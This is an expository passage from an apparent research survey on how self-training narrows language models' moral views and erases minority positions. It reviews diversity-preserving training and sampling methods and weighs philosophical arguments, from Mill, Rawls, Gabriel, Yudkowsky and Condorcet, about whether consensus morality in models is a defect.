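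Predicting how an individual will rate answers takes many ratings from that person. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each participant rated only five answers, far too few to distinguish a settled moral outlook from careless rating. Even accurate predictions protect a minority view only if the developer acts on them, for example by giving each group its own reward.

### Principles chosen by the public

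People can also influence training by choosing the principles that a model judge applies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting public constitution and a comparison model on principles its staff had written.

The publicly guided model showed less social bias than the comparison model across nine dimensions, such as race, religion and disability, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the comparison model refused. The two models showed similar political leanings on opinion-survey questions, so a public constitution doesn't necessarily change a model's political answers much.

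The procedure also favoured principles with support across groups of voters. A principle that 5% of participants strongly supported and everyone else rejected would not have passed. However, a majority can choose a principle that protects dissenters, and the public constitution did ask for balanced answers that reflect all sides. Such a principle supports Overton pluralism, but it does not require the model to endorse a minority view 5% of the time. A model still applied the principles and labelled the answers, so its errors about what counts as a fair statement of a view could enter the data.

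### Practical limits

Human data from small groups is expensive. A developer would need to sample about 10,000 Swedes at random to find 500 who condemn abortion, and 50,000 to find 500 who hold a view with 1% support. Screening questions reduce the cost of the full interviews, but only if the developer already knows which views to look for. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text in training datasets, even at conservative wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They add that communities unable to pay may turn to synthetic data.

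Web text is cheaper, but some of it is machine-written. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. If 30% of the supposedly human half of a mix came from models with the same narrowed views, only 35% of the mix would be human, and the dissenting view in the earlier calculation would settle at 2.3% instead of 3.1%. Jarvis and colleagues also warn that detectors can be unreliable, so filtering out machine-written text may not solve the problem.

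Schaeffer and colleagues note that developers could set aside human text from before synthetic data filled the web, and that the leading laboratories have already collected such text. But an archive preserves opinions in the proportions of its time. Text that matched Kenyan opinion in 2013 would show a majority condemning divorce, although only 30% of Kenyans did by 2025. Developers who want their human data to reflect current views have to keep collecting new text, while human text is becoming harder to identify.

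Model-written candidate answers also limit what human ratings can add. In the study by Ali and colleagues, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote every answer. Deliberately varied candidates, like those in Community Alignment, reduce this problem. Raters could also write their own answer when no candidate expresses their view. This would cost more per rating but could add a view that the model no longer offers.

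## Tests of training and sampling methods designed for diversity

Keeping human data in the training set brings in dissent from outside the model. Researchers have also changed training and sampling methods to make models' own answers vary more. Much of this work aims to produce livelier stories or to search more widely for solutions to maths problems, and its measures of variety may miss differences between moral positions.

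### Varied wording and varied views

Suppose a model gives these three answers when asked whether abortion is acceptable:

- "Yes. Every woman may decide what happens to her own body."
- "I see no wrong in it, since early embryos cannot feel or want anything."
- "I see wrong in it, though early embryos cannot feel or want anything."

The top two answers have no words in common, but both approve of abortion. The bottom two disagree with each other, though their wording is almost identical. A diversity score based on distinct words would therefore be higher for a model that gave the top two answers than for one that gave the bottom two.

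Grouping answers by meaning is better, provided the groups separate opposing verdicts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. After alignment, 40–79% of its questions produced answers with only one meaning. That may be fine for a factual question, but if it happened on a contested moral question, extra samples would add only new phrasing.

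### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two ways a model can use examples in its prompt. Sometimes the examples only remind it how to do a task with one right answer, such as translation. In other cases they contain new information that should override its expectations, such as how a particular person answered earlier survey questions. The researchers call the ability to use this new information in-context steerability.

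One study found that ordinary instruction tuning often makes models less steerable. Across three model families, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons on steerability tasks, and more accurate in only 7. On standard tests of ability, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to change, or train them too heavily on questions with a single answer, but they did not test these explanations.

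Their remedy starts with Spectrum Suite, which contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks involve opinions and judgments that differ from person to person. Others use interchangeable texts, such as poems in one format, or random draws of numbers. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives a series of examples in random order, such as one person's answers to several survey questions. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the examples before it. Only errors on the answers affect the weights.

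The loss for each answer is −ln of the probability the model assigned to that answer. If 5% of the answers condemn abortion and the model gives condemnation a probability of q, the average loss is −0.05 ln q − 0.95 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 5%. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but its data usually pairs each prompt with one target response. Spectrum Suite includes many valid answers to the same task, so the model has to learn their distribution. Training makes only one pass through the data, which limits memorisation.

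The table averages results for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks from sources outside the training data.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting a person's next World Values Survey answer | 41.6% | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy on that task | 1.6 points | 14.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
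| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from international survey results | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |

Spectrum Tuning barely changed accuracy on the World Values Survey, so the main gain was in the probability given to people's actual answers. The instruction-tuned Gemma gave a person's actual answer a probability of 1.7% (geometric mean), while the Spectrum-tuned version gave it 26%. This matters for minority views because a model that gives a dissenting answer a probability near zero will almost never write it.

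The survey results are encouraging but too coarse to show whether small minority views survive. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the square of the distance used earlier for the Swedish example. Losing the 5% view entirely in that example produced a divergence of less than 0.03, about a third of the Spectrum-tuned models' average of 0.086.

The count of distinct answers has a different weakness, because it treats any two answers as different unless their text is identical. That works for short answers that a program can check, but in answers about abortion, every rewording of the majority view would count as a new position.

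Sorensen and colleagues also applied their method to instruction-tuned models. Average divergence across seven datasets fell from 0.228 to 0.069, as low as when they started from pretrained models. Either instruction tuning had suppressed this variety without destroying it, or the new training data restored it.

Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse on standard benchmarks than instruction-tuned ones, and they often ignore requests such as "in five words". Given only a description, they produced valid answers more than 60% of the time, compared with over 70% for instruction-tuned models. Sorensen (2025), in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes the method as improving both instruction-following and pluralism, which is true relative to pretrained models. The method supports distributional and steerable pluralism. A developer could use a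 Spectrum-tuned model to write training data while offering users a different one.

### Preference training that rewards unusual answers

DPO often contrasts a model's highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one, so other good answers get no support. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers choose the pair. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a threshold defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Developers then train the model to prefer the most unusual high-scoring answer to the most typical low-scoring one. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that a model judge picked it as the most different.

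In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. On average, 24% of these details were distinct before training. Ordinary DPO, with fresh answers at every training step, reduced this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54% at about the same quality score. The new method's result was 45.6 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, or more than six times as high, though the paper's summary describes it as 45.6% more diverse.

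In the story tests, raising the threshold increased diversity but lowered quality. With a threshold of 10%, stories had 4% more distinct words than under DPO and a reward score about 1% lower. With a threshold of 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and a score 7% lower.

These tests measured names, jobs and words, so they don't show whether the method preserves moral positions. Of the three ways to define "unusual", only the model judge could be prompted to look for different verdicts. When models listed keywords for stories, using the judge produced 2% more distinct words than the original model, compared with 35% more when the method favoured improbable answers. A judge that preserved opinions might still add few new words.

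Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-scoring answers to have similar probabilities. This aim is related to distributional pluralism, but it spreads probability evenly across those answers rather than matching the share of the public that holds each view. If their method favours improbable wording, it could choose an ornate defence of the majority's view on abortion over a plain statement of the minority's. Training can also prefer an answer that condemns abortion only if the reward model already scores it near the top.

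Another approach changes the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes work by Slocum and colleagues that splits the penalty into two parts, one for the variety of answers (entropy, with weight α) and one for closeness to the reference model π₀ (cross-entropy, with weight β). With reward r, ideal training makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). Preference matching is the case where α is 1 and β is 0. When β is half of α, a view that starts at 5% and earns the same reward as its rival rises to 19%. The extra weight on variety can therefore inflate a minority view even when raters have no preference between it and its rival.

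### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss of variety to raters' preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. If the reward includes a familiarity term α ln π₀(y), where α now measures the strength of this bias, training raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and then rescales them. With a power of 2, a view that starts at 5% falls to 0.3% even if raters consider both views equally good. However, the evidence concerns familiar text, so a minority view expressed in familiar language might escape much of the penalty.

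The method changes only the prompt. The developer asks the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. Asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes should come closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter model writing poems scored 10.8% for diversity with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. The base model scored 45.4%. These scores measure differences in embeddings, which can reflect style and subject as well as opinion. Verbalized Sampling reduced quality less in larger models than in smaller ones, and the larger models' gains in diversity were 1.5 to 2 times as large. Variants that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns improved quality in the larger models.

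Verbalized Sampling's request for probabilities may add little diversity. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a simple request for a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for every possible answer, or slightly worse. In one comparison on simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when it was asked for every possible answer and 87% with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

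Stated probabilities are useful when a model can describe a distribution but can't sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. A developer can avoid this problem by using an ordinary random number generator to choose among the model's answers according to their stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this in simulated conversations about giving to charity, and Verbalized Sampling brought the donation amounts closer to those of real people.

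For moral questions, the developer would do better to ask the model for probabilities of verdicts than of whole texts. Almost any particular paragraph is improbable, so a request for improbable answers could return the majority's verdict in unusual wording. Even a good result would reflect the wrong population. When asked to name US states, one model gave probabilities close to the states' relative frequencies in a web corpus, and web text about abortion need not match Swedish opinion. Drawing one answer at a time is a rough form of distributional pluralism, while showing a user all five answers is closer to Overton pluralism.

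### Steering to communities and values

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) was an early attempt to serve all three kinds of pluralism. The researchers trained six small "community" models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. These models commented on a question, and a larger model used the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarised all of them.
- For steerable pluralism, it answered from the comment that best fitted the requested group.
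- For distributional pluralism, it produced a set of answer probabilities from each comment, then averaged them using each community's share of the population.

The summaries covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average, which is better evidence about viewpoints than a count of distinct words. The researchers ran two tests of distributional pluralism. The first compared the model's answers about a named country with real survey responses from that country. The second used moral dilemmas and was less suitable for studying minority views, because it defined the ideal answer as 100% for one option on a clear-cut dilemma and 50% for each on an ambiguous one. A model that preserved a real 5% minority view on a clear-cut dilemma would therefore score worse than one that erased it.

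The 2024 system performs poorly with newer models. In the VALUEFLOW paper, Kim and colleagues compared it with a prompt that only named a demographic group and with one that gave a profile of the group's values, built from 5% of the data in an American opinion survey. The table shows how often each method predicted a group's most common answer.

| Model | Group named in the prompt | Modular Pluralism | Value profile |
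|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

Value profiles did best on average, but the test measures only whether a model knows each group's majority view. A model could score 100% without ever expressing the opinion of the 7% of Swedish Christians who condemn abortion.

Kim and colleagues also asked ten models to support or reject 32 values strongly or slightly. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers a great deal, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when asked to reject benevolence or concern for all people. Support for conformity hardly changed in either direction. When a prompt assigned five values at different strengths, the most strongly supported one dominated the answer, and the answer was usually closer to neutral on values the model was told to reject. A model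 asked to write as someone with strong traditional beliefs and mild sympathy for women seeking abortions might therefore leave out the sympathy.

VALUEFLOW supports steerable pluralism and measures values instead of wording. But people can appeal to the same value and reach different verdicts, as they do with benevolence in the abortion debate.

Training a separate module for each group may preserve more disagreement within groups than prompting does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which uses trained modules, on 193 survey questions. Across ten groups, persona prompts produced only one answer to an average of 9.8 questions per group, compared with 2.5 for the modules. People can also be grouped by values inferred from their judgments. Sorensen found that these clusters predicted the judgments far better than the same number of demographic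 groups did.

### Whether the gains last over several rounds

The main results for these methods come from single models, not from repeated self-training on moral questions. In a single round of distillation, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 maths problems that other models had written using Verbalized Sampling. These models averaged 36.1% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for models trained on problems from ordinary prompts.

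In Lanchantin and colleagues' test with fresh answers at every training step, which is closer to a self-training loop, DPO reduced variety and their method increased it. *PRISM* (2026) reports that its training method, which is unrelated to the PRISM conversations about values, preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on maths and code. Both results make it plausible that such methods would slow the loss of minority views over several rounds, but this is an inference.

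How long the protection lasts probably depends on where the variety comes from. Verbalized Sampling and Diverse Preference Optimization draw on the current model, so they can recover only what it can still produce. If one of these methods slowed the loss so that a view starting at 5% lost a fifth of its remaining share each round, the view would still fall to about 0.5% after ten rounds. Spectrum Tuning could instead reuse the same human survey answers every round, which would work like a human anchor. Developers could also leave community models unchanged while they retrain the main model, but the community models would gradually fall behind public opinion.

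### Invented positions and inflated fringes

A model told to give five moral positions will try to give five, even if people hold only three. The other two may be inventions or rewordings of the first three, and the next model would learn from them as if they were real. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too little spread and too much (over-dispersion) as faults.

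Inflating a real but rare view is just as easy. Suppose a developer uses Diverse Preference Optimization with 100 answers per prompt and defines "unusual" as expressing the rarest view. If condemning answers pass the quality threshold and make up 5% of the model's answers, one would be preferred for 99% of prompts. If they make up 1%, one would be preferred for 63%. Training could then make a rare view common. This could do serious harm if the view is dangerous, and Kim and colleagues warn that people could misuse steering to amplify harmful ideologies.

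The objection is strong against methods that reward variety without a target. It is weaker against Spectrum Tuning, whose loss penalises a model for expressing a view held by 5% of people in 20% of its answers, as well as for never expressing it. Developers can also use surveys to check whether anyone holds a position and how common it is. But a survey's answer options can leave out real positions, so a developer who deletes everything absent from the survey may remove an uncommon view along with the invented ones. Interviews in which people explain their views in their own words would help developers tell uncommon views from invented ones.

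Too much variety is also less harmful among candidate answers than in the final training data, because raters can reject a position that none of them hold. Negatively correlated sampling, for example, deliberately over-represents uncommon values among the answers it offers raters. The developer would still need to avoid training only on the most popular choice.

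## Arguments over whether convergence on consensus morality is a defect

Methods that restore a moral view held by 5% of Swedes can also spread one that does serious harm, so developers need some account of why uncommon moral views are worth keeping. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, usually with governments and churches in mind. Some of their arguments support having a model continue to endorse a minority view as its own answer, while others support only keeping its ability to represent the view on request.

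### Mill's defence of dissent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that humanity has no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter has to silence humanity. If the dissenter is right, everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake, and they can rule this out only by assuming they are infallible. If the dissenter is wrong, people who never have to answer objections come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice, and in time they forget what it means as well as why they believe it.

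Mill thought that more often each side has part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill considered popular opinion closer to the truth than Rousseau's, but thought Rousseau's contained exactly the truths that popular opinion lacked, such as the worth of a simple life. Similarly, someone could think abortion acceptable and still learn something from its opponents. Counting a model's verdicts would miss the loss of such partial truths, but counting the reasons it gives might catch it. Russo and colleagues found that models give a much narrower range of reasons than people do.

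Mill was writing mainly about coercion, and a model that never condemns abortion doesn't stop anyone else from condemning it. But he also worried about social disapproval. In the England of his day, he wrote, it "roots out no opinions", yet it confined unpopular ones to a few studious people, with no influence on public life. Something similar could happen to a view that survives in books and churches but that widely used models hardly ever mention.

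Very little of this requires a model to endorse the minority view. Mill wanted people to hear dissent from those who sincerely believe it, because teachers who reject a view tend to present it alongside a refutation. A model writing from an assigned viewpoint may not meet that standard. But where no opponents exist, Mill thought it essential to imagine them and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could find. He regretted that his age had no replacement for the debates of Socrates, and a model that argues the dissenting case well on request might provide one.

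Mill says that on open practical questions, the opinion that most deserves encouragement is whichever is in the minority at the time. That could justify giving it more than its proportional share of a model's answers. Yet he also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and saw this growth as almost a measure of human well-being. He thought that whether convergence is healthy or dangerous depends on whether the accepted view is true.

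### Reforms that began with minorities

Mill supports his argument with examples of majorities that were badly wrong. An Athenian court put Socrates to death for impiety and immorality, and Mill believes the judges honestly thought him guilty. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill admired, persecuted Christians because he feared that their religion would dissolve society. William MacAskill makes a similar point about slavery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Most societies had long accepted slavery, and a few Quakers were among the first to campaign against it. MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable.

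This record is a biased sample because people remember the minority views that later became widely accepted, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of unpopular moral views turn out to be right. For every early abolitionist, there may have been many people with an equally unpopular view that deserved to disappear. Mill's argument still holds if losing a correct view does much more harm than keeping a mistaken one available. That is plausible for most views, but not for those that would lead to serious harm if more people adopted them.

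Mill also argues that persecution can defeat truth. The Reformation, he says, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. In his view, the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it. If a model trains only on its own answers and a view's share of those answers reaches zero, rediscovery depends on people who do their moral thinking without the model.

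### Fixing present values in place

A moral mistake does more damage if later generations can't correct it. Qiu and colleagues give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs that lock-in could entrench. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could make the values of one group or period last indefinitely. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and people today may be making errors of the same kind.

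Self-training alone seems unlikely to lock in a society's values. Developers replace their models often and can collect new human data, and newer models in several families make more varied factual claims than older ones. Lock-in becomes more likely if people increasingly take their moral views from models, because new human training data would then reflect the same consensus.

The lock-in argument is also a problem for anyone who wants a model's answers to match a survey. A model that condemned abortion in 5% of its answers forever, because 5% of Swedes did so in 2025, would also fix present opinion in place. To prevent lock-in, a model needs to keep arguments that could change people's minds, including some that almost nobody accepts yet.

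### What citizens can claim from widely used systems

Fairness is a reason to protect dissent even if the dissenters are wrong. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI, not to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Designing a powerful technology around one doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination.

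Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different outlooks already share, that they would choose without knowing their own beliefs or social position (the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance"), or that they adopt through voting and discussion. Behind the veil, a woman who might turn out to be among the 5% has good reason to want a model that describes her view fairly, and less reason to want one that picks verdicts at random in proportion to public opinion, since it does her little good if one stranger in twenty happens to get her verdict.

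A vote gives someone with a minority moral view weaker protection because she can be outvoted. Gabriel adds that, according to theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others, every rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one violates some very mild condition of reasonableness. Even a well-run vote therefore depends on choices that the losers could dispute.

How much she can claim also depends on the kind of system. Gabriel expects that people would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system built into schools or health care, and he thinks legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI. A newspaper may take a side on abortion, and readers who dislike it can buy another, but the comparison with AI models is weaker if every competing model takes the same side. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence in their 2024 roadmap that unfairness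 increases when many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

### Reasons to welcome convergence

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, if abortion is permissible, a model whose outputs no longer condemn it has lost a false answer, much like a model whose outputs no longer claim that the sun orbits the earth.

If moral realism is true, convergence on the moral truth is desirable, but models may still converge on a false view. If one model converged on the Swedish majority's view of abortion and another on the Indonesian majority's opposite view, a realist would normally conclude that at least one of them was wrong. Gabriel considers the dispute over realism less important than it seems, because developers can only align a model with beliefs about value. People who doubt that moral facts exist can still want a model aligned with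 such beliefs, for example because shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate.

Reflective equilibrium, a method that Rawls made central to moral philosophy, is another route to agreement. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. If many people did this with the same information and ended up agreeing, their agreement would deserve respect. But people who start from different convictions may reach different stable positions. The stable state that repeated self-training can reach is only superficially similar, since a model's answers can stop changing simply because the rarer ones have disappeared, without anyone having compared a judgment with a principle.

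### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a more ambitious case for convergence. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, then in a sense Fred wants box B. Similarly, some moral disagreements might disappear if everyone knew the same facts and had considered the same arguments.

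The plan includes protections for minorities. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and that blocking an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. He also writes that the system should leave options open if humanity's future choices can't yet be predicted. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account, gives the example that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few other people would gain much from it.

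Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 addition to that account that giving minorities this kind of influence is risky. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and a randomly chosen person rules the world if negotiations fail. Failure would then give everyone else a 99% chance of heaven (+1) and a 1% chance of hell (−100), for an average of −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the malicious 1% could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that negotiations should not start from such a lottery.

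Training on approved answers is very different from extrapolating people's views, because raters judge answers by what they know and believe now, and nobody works out what they would think after learning more. Developers also can't excuse the loss of a view by supposing that its supporters would abandon it on reflection. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's answer.

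### Shared rules without a shared doctrine

Rawls came to think that a free society would always contain conflicting moral and religious doctrines, and he looked for a more limited agreement that could hold it together. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argues that an arrangement based only on self-interest or group interest is a "mere modus vivendi", which lasts only while circumstances favour it. An overlapping consensus is more stable because people support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own doctrines. *Justice As Fairness* (1985) describes this consensus as including all the opposing philosophical and religious doctrines likely to persist.

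Gabriel applies this idea to AI and suggests human rights as a possible basis. Some people support human rights because they consider life sacred, some because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Shared rules for a language model might require honesty and forbid help with violence, and Catholics and secular liberals could accept them for different reasons. Convergence on such rules would be a success, and it wouldn't require the model's answers about abortion to converge.

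However, the agreement may be limited. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

Rights don't settle the abortion debate either, since one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a right to control one's own body. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* raises a related problem for Rawls, who thinks it unreasonable to expect people to endorse a doctrine that conflicts with their own reasonable doctrine. The essay argues that a constitution based on a political principle could face the same objection, because calling the principle political doesn't make it fairer to impose on reasonable people who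 reject it.

### Views that license serious harm

None of these arguments requires a model to promote every view that somebody holds. Mill's comes closest, since he says people should be free to profess and discuss any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others consider it, including the doctrine that killing a tyrant is lawful. He would allow punishment for urging a specific killing only if an overt act followed and was probably connected to the urging. But limiting when speakers can be punished doesn't oblige a printer to publish a pamphlet, or a developer to have a model argue its case to millions of users.

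A view's harmfulness is a better reason to withhold support from it than its rarity, and this reason applies to majority views too. Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity roughly requires citizens to offer one another terms they believe others could reasonably accept as free and equal people. *Public Reason Revisited* rejects doctrines as unreasonable if they fail this test. A doctrine that called for enslaving a minority would fail it however many people agreed.

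Mill gives historical reasons not to apply such tests too confidently. He recounts that Socrates's accusers called him a corrupter of youth, and that Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he believed he was protecting society. Mill concludes that whether an opinion is harmful is a matter of opinion and needs as much discussion as whether it is true. This favours having a model withhold endorsement of a view over removing all its knowledge of that view. If the model can still explain what a dangerous doctrine claims and why people accept it, users can examine the case for calling it dangerous.

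### When agreement is evidence

One argument for trusting a consensus is that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed when this reasoning works. Suppose eleven judges choose between two answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11, or about 75%, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. Eleven copies of one judge always vote together, so their majority is right only 60% of the time.

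| Judges, each right 60% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Eleven copies of one judge | 60% |
| Copies of three independent judges, in groups of five, three and three | 65% |
| Eleven independent judges | 75% |
| 101 independent judges | 98% |

If two answers seem equally likely at first and each judge is right 60% of the time, agreement among eleven independent judges raises the odds that they are right to about 86 to 1. Agreement among eleven copies of one judge raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single judge when judges are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven independent judges is right only about 25% of the time.

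A model's 10,000 answers about abortion all come from one set of weights, and under self-training the next model learns from those answers. Their agreement is therefore much more like agreement among copies than among independent judges. Agreement between companies' models is also weaker evidence than it appears if the models learned from the same web text or from one another. Qiu and colleagues show how people can make the problem worse by treating a model that has already learned from their opinions as an independent source.

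People in a human majority don't form their views fully independently either. Mill remarks that the same causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Swedes who accept abortion grew up with many of the same influences. But dissenters influence one another too, and people who learned their view in the same few churches are not independent judges. A lack of independence weakens the evidence a consensus provides, but it doesn't add evidence for the dissenting view.

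The calculation assumes that moral questions have right answers, so people who deny this need another reason to value agreement. It also leaves out agreement that comes from good reasons. Mathematicians who accept a theorem after checking the same proof haven't reached it independently, yet their agreement is excellent evidence because they would probably have rejected a flawed proof.

### Whether selection responds to reasons

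When outputs are selected for training by reward, the quality of an argument can matter only if it affects the reward. If raters score answers by whether they like the conclusion, a strong case against abortion scores lower than a mediocre case for accepting it, and the next model learns from the mediocre one. With random sampling, neither quality nor approval affects which outputs are kept, and a view may disappear because it was rare.

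Mill distinguishes between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. The distinction applies here because a consensus that forms after a filter has removed the objections hasn't been tested against them.

Defenders of self-training can reply that models also weigh arguments. During critique and revision, a model looks for faults in its own answers, and developers can tell a model judge to score the reasoning and ignore the conclusion. A model can consider more arguments than a hurried rater. People also learn much of their morality through approval and disapproval, but they can still respond to reasons.

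This reply shows that selection could respond to reasons, but there is little evidence that it does so on moral questions. Cues about popularity have swayed models even on factual questions. If one model judges every answer, any blind spot in its reasoning affects them all.

Researchers could test whether a developer's selection process responds mainly to the reasons given for a moral conclusion or to the conclusion itself. They would collect strong and weak arguments for both sides of several moral questions, have people from both sides rate their strength, and run the arguments through the process. If it responds mainly to reasons, replacing a strong argument with a weak one should change the score more than reversing the conclusion does.

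Yudkowsky counts a change in moral belief as progress if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A developer who finds that a view has disappeared could look for a fact or argument that would explain why, and without one would have little reason to call the disappearance progress.

### Endorsing a consensus while representing dissent

One compromise would have a model give the consensus view as its own answer but remain able to argue for dissenting views. For example, a model that says abortion is acceptable would still, if asked, write a case against it that opponents of abortion would recognise as their own.

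This would satisfy much of Mill's argument, since dissenters would get a hearing and everyone else could learn the objections that defenders of the consensus have to answer. Users seeking advice would get consistent answers, and developers wouldn't need to make the model promote atrocities or treat every view as equally credible.

But a user who has never heard a serious argument against abortion is unlikely to ask for one, so the model would also have to mention the main dissenting views without being asked, an approach called Overton pluralism. Even then, the model's verdict, repeated to millions of people, may influence them more than its summary of the other side. And if every dissenting argument comes with a rebuttal, users get the kind of second-hand account that Mill thought inadequate.

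Models may lose the ability to represent dissent if each round of training data includes only the consensus, because later models are trained on fewer examples of how dissenters reason. To prevent this, developers would need to keep dissenting arguments in the data as answers to requests for them, and have people who hold those views check the results after each round.

The compromise also leaves open which consensus to endorse. A model that followed local opinion would tell Swedes that abortion is acceptable and Indonesians that it is wrong. Gabriel denies that a society's accepted values are always permissible. A model could instead stay neutral on questions that divide the world. That would avoid imposing a view on abortion, but it would be a poor response to disagreement over whether to enslave a minority.

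Deciding which dissenting views are reasonable is harder still. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if it has either popular support or suggestive evidence, and they allow further restrictions for safety. The first abolitionists would have failed a test of popular support alone. A test of evidence requires someone to judge what counts as evidence for a moral claim. Rawls's reciprocity criterion depends on what a doctrine demands of other people, but the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about whether those people include a fetus.

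It is also unclear who should make these decisions. Developers understand their systems but have commercial interests. Mill denies that governments may decide which opinions people hear, even with the public's support. A majority vote would let the majority decide how much dissent from its own views to allow, and someone would have to choose the members of a panel that included dissenters. Gabriel wants a process that is fair, inclusive and able to deal with widespread moral error, which a simple vote does not guarantee.

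Whoever decides which views a model is not allowed to represent, developers could publish a list of those views, with reasons, and let people who hold them contest the decision. The list might still be wrong, but publishing it would let people challenge exclusions they otherwise wouldn't know about.
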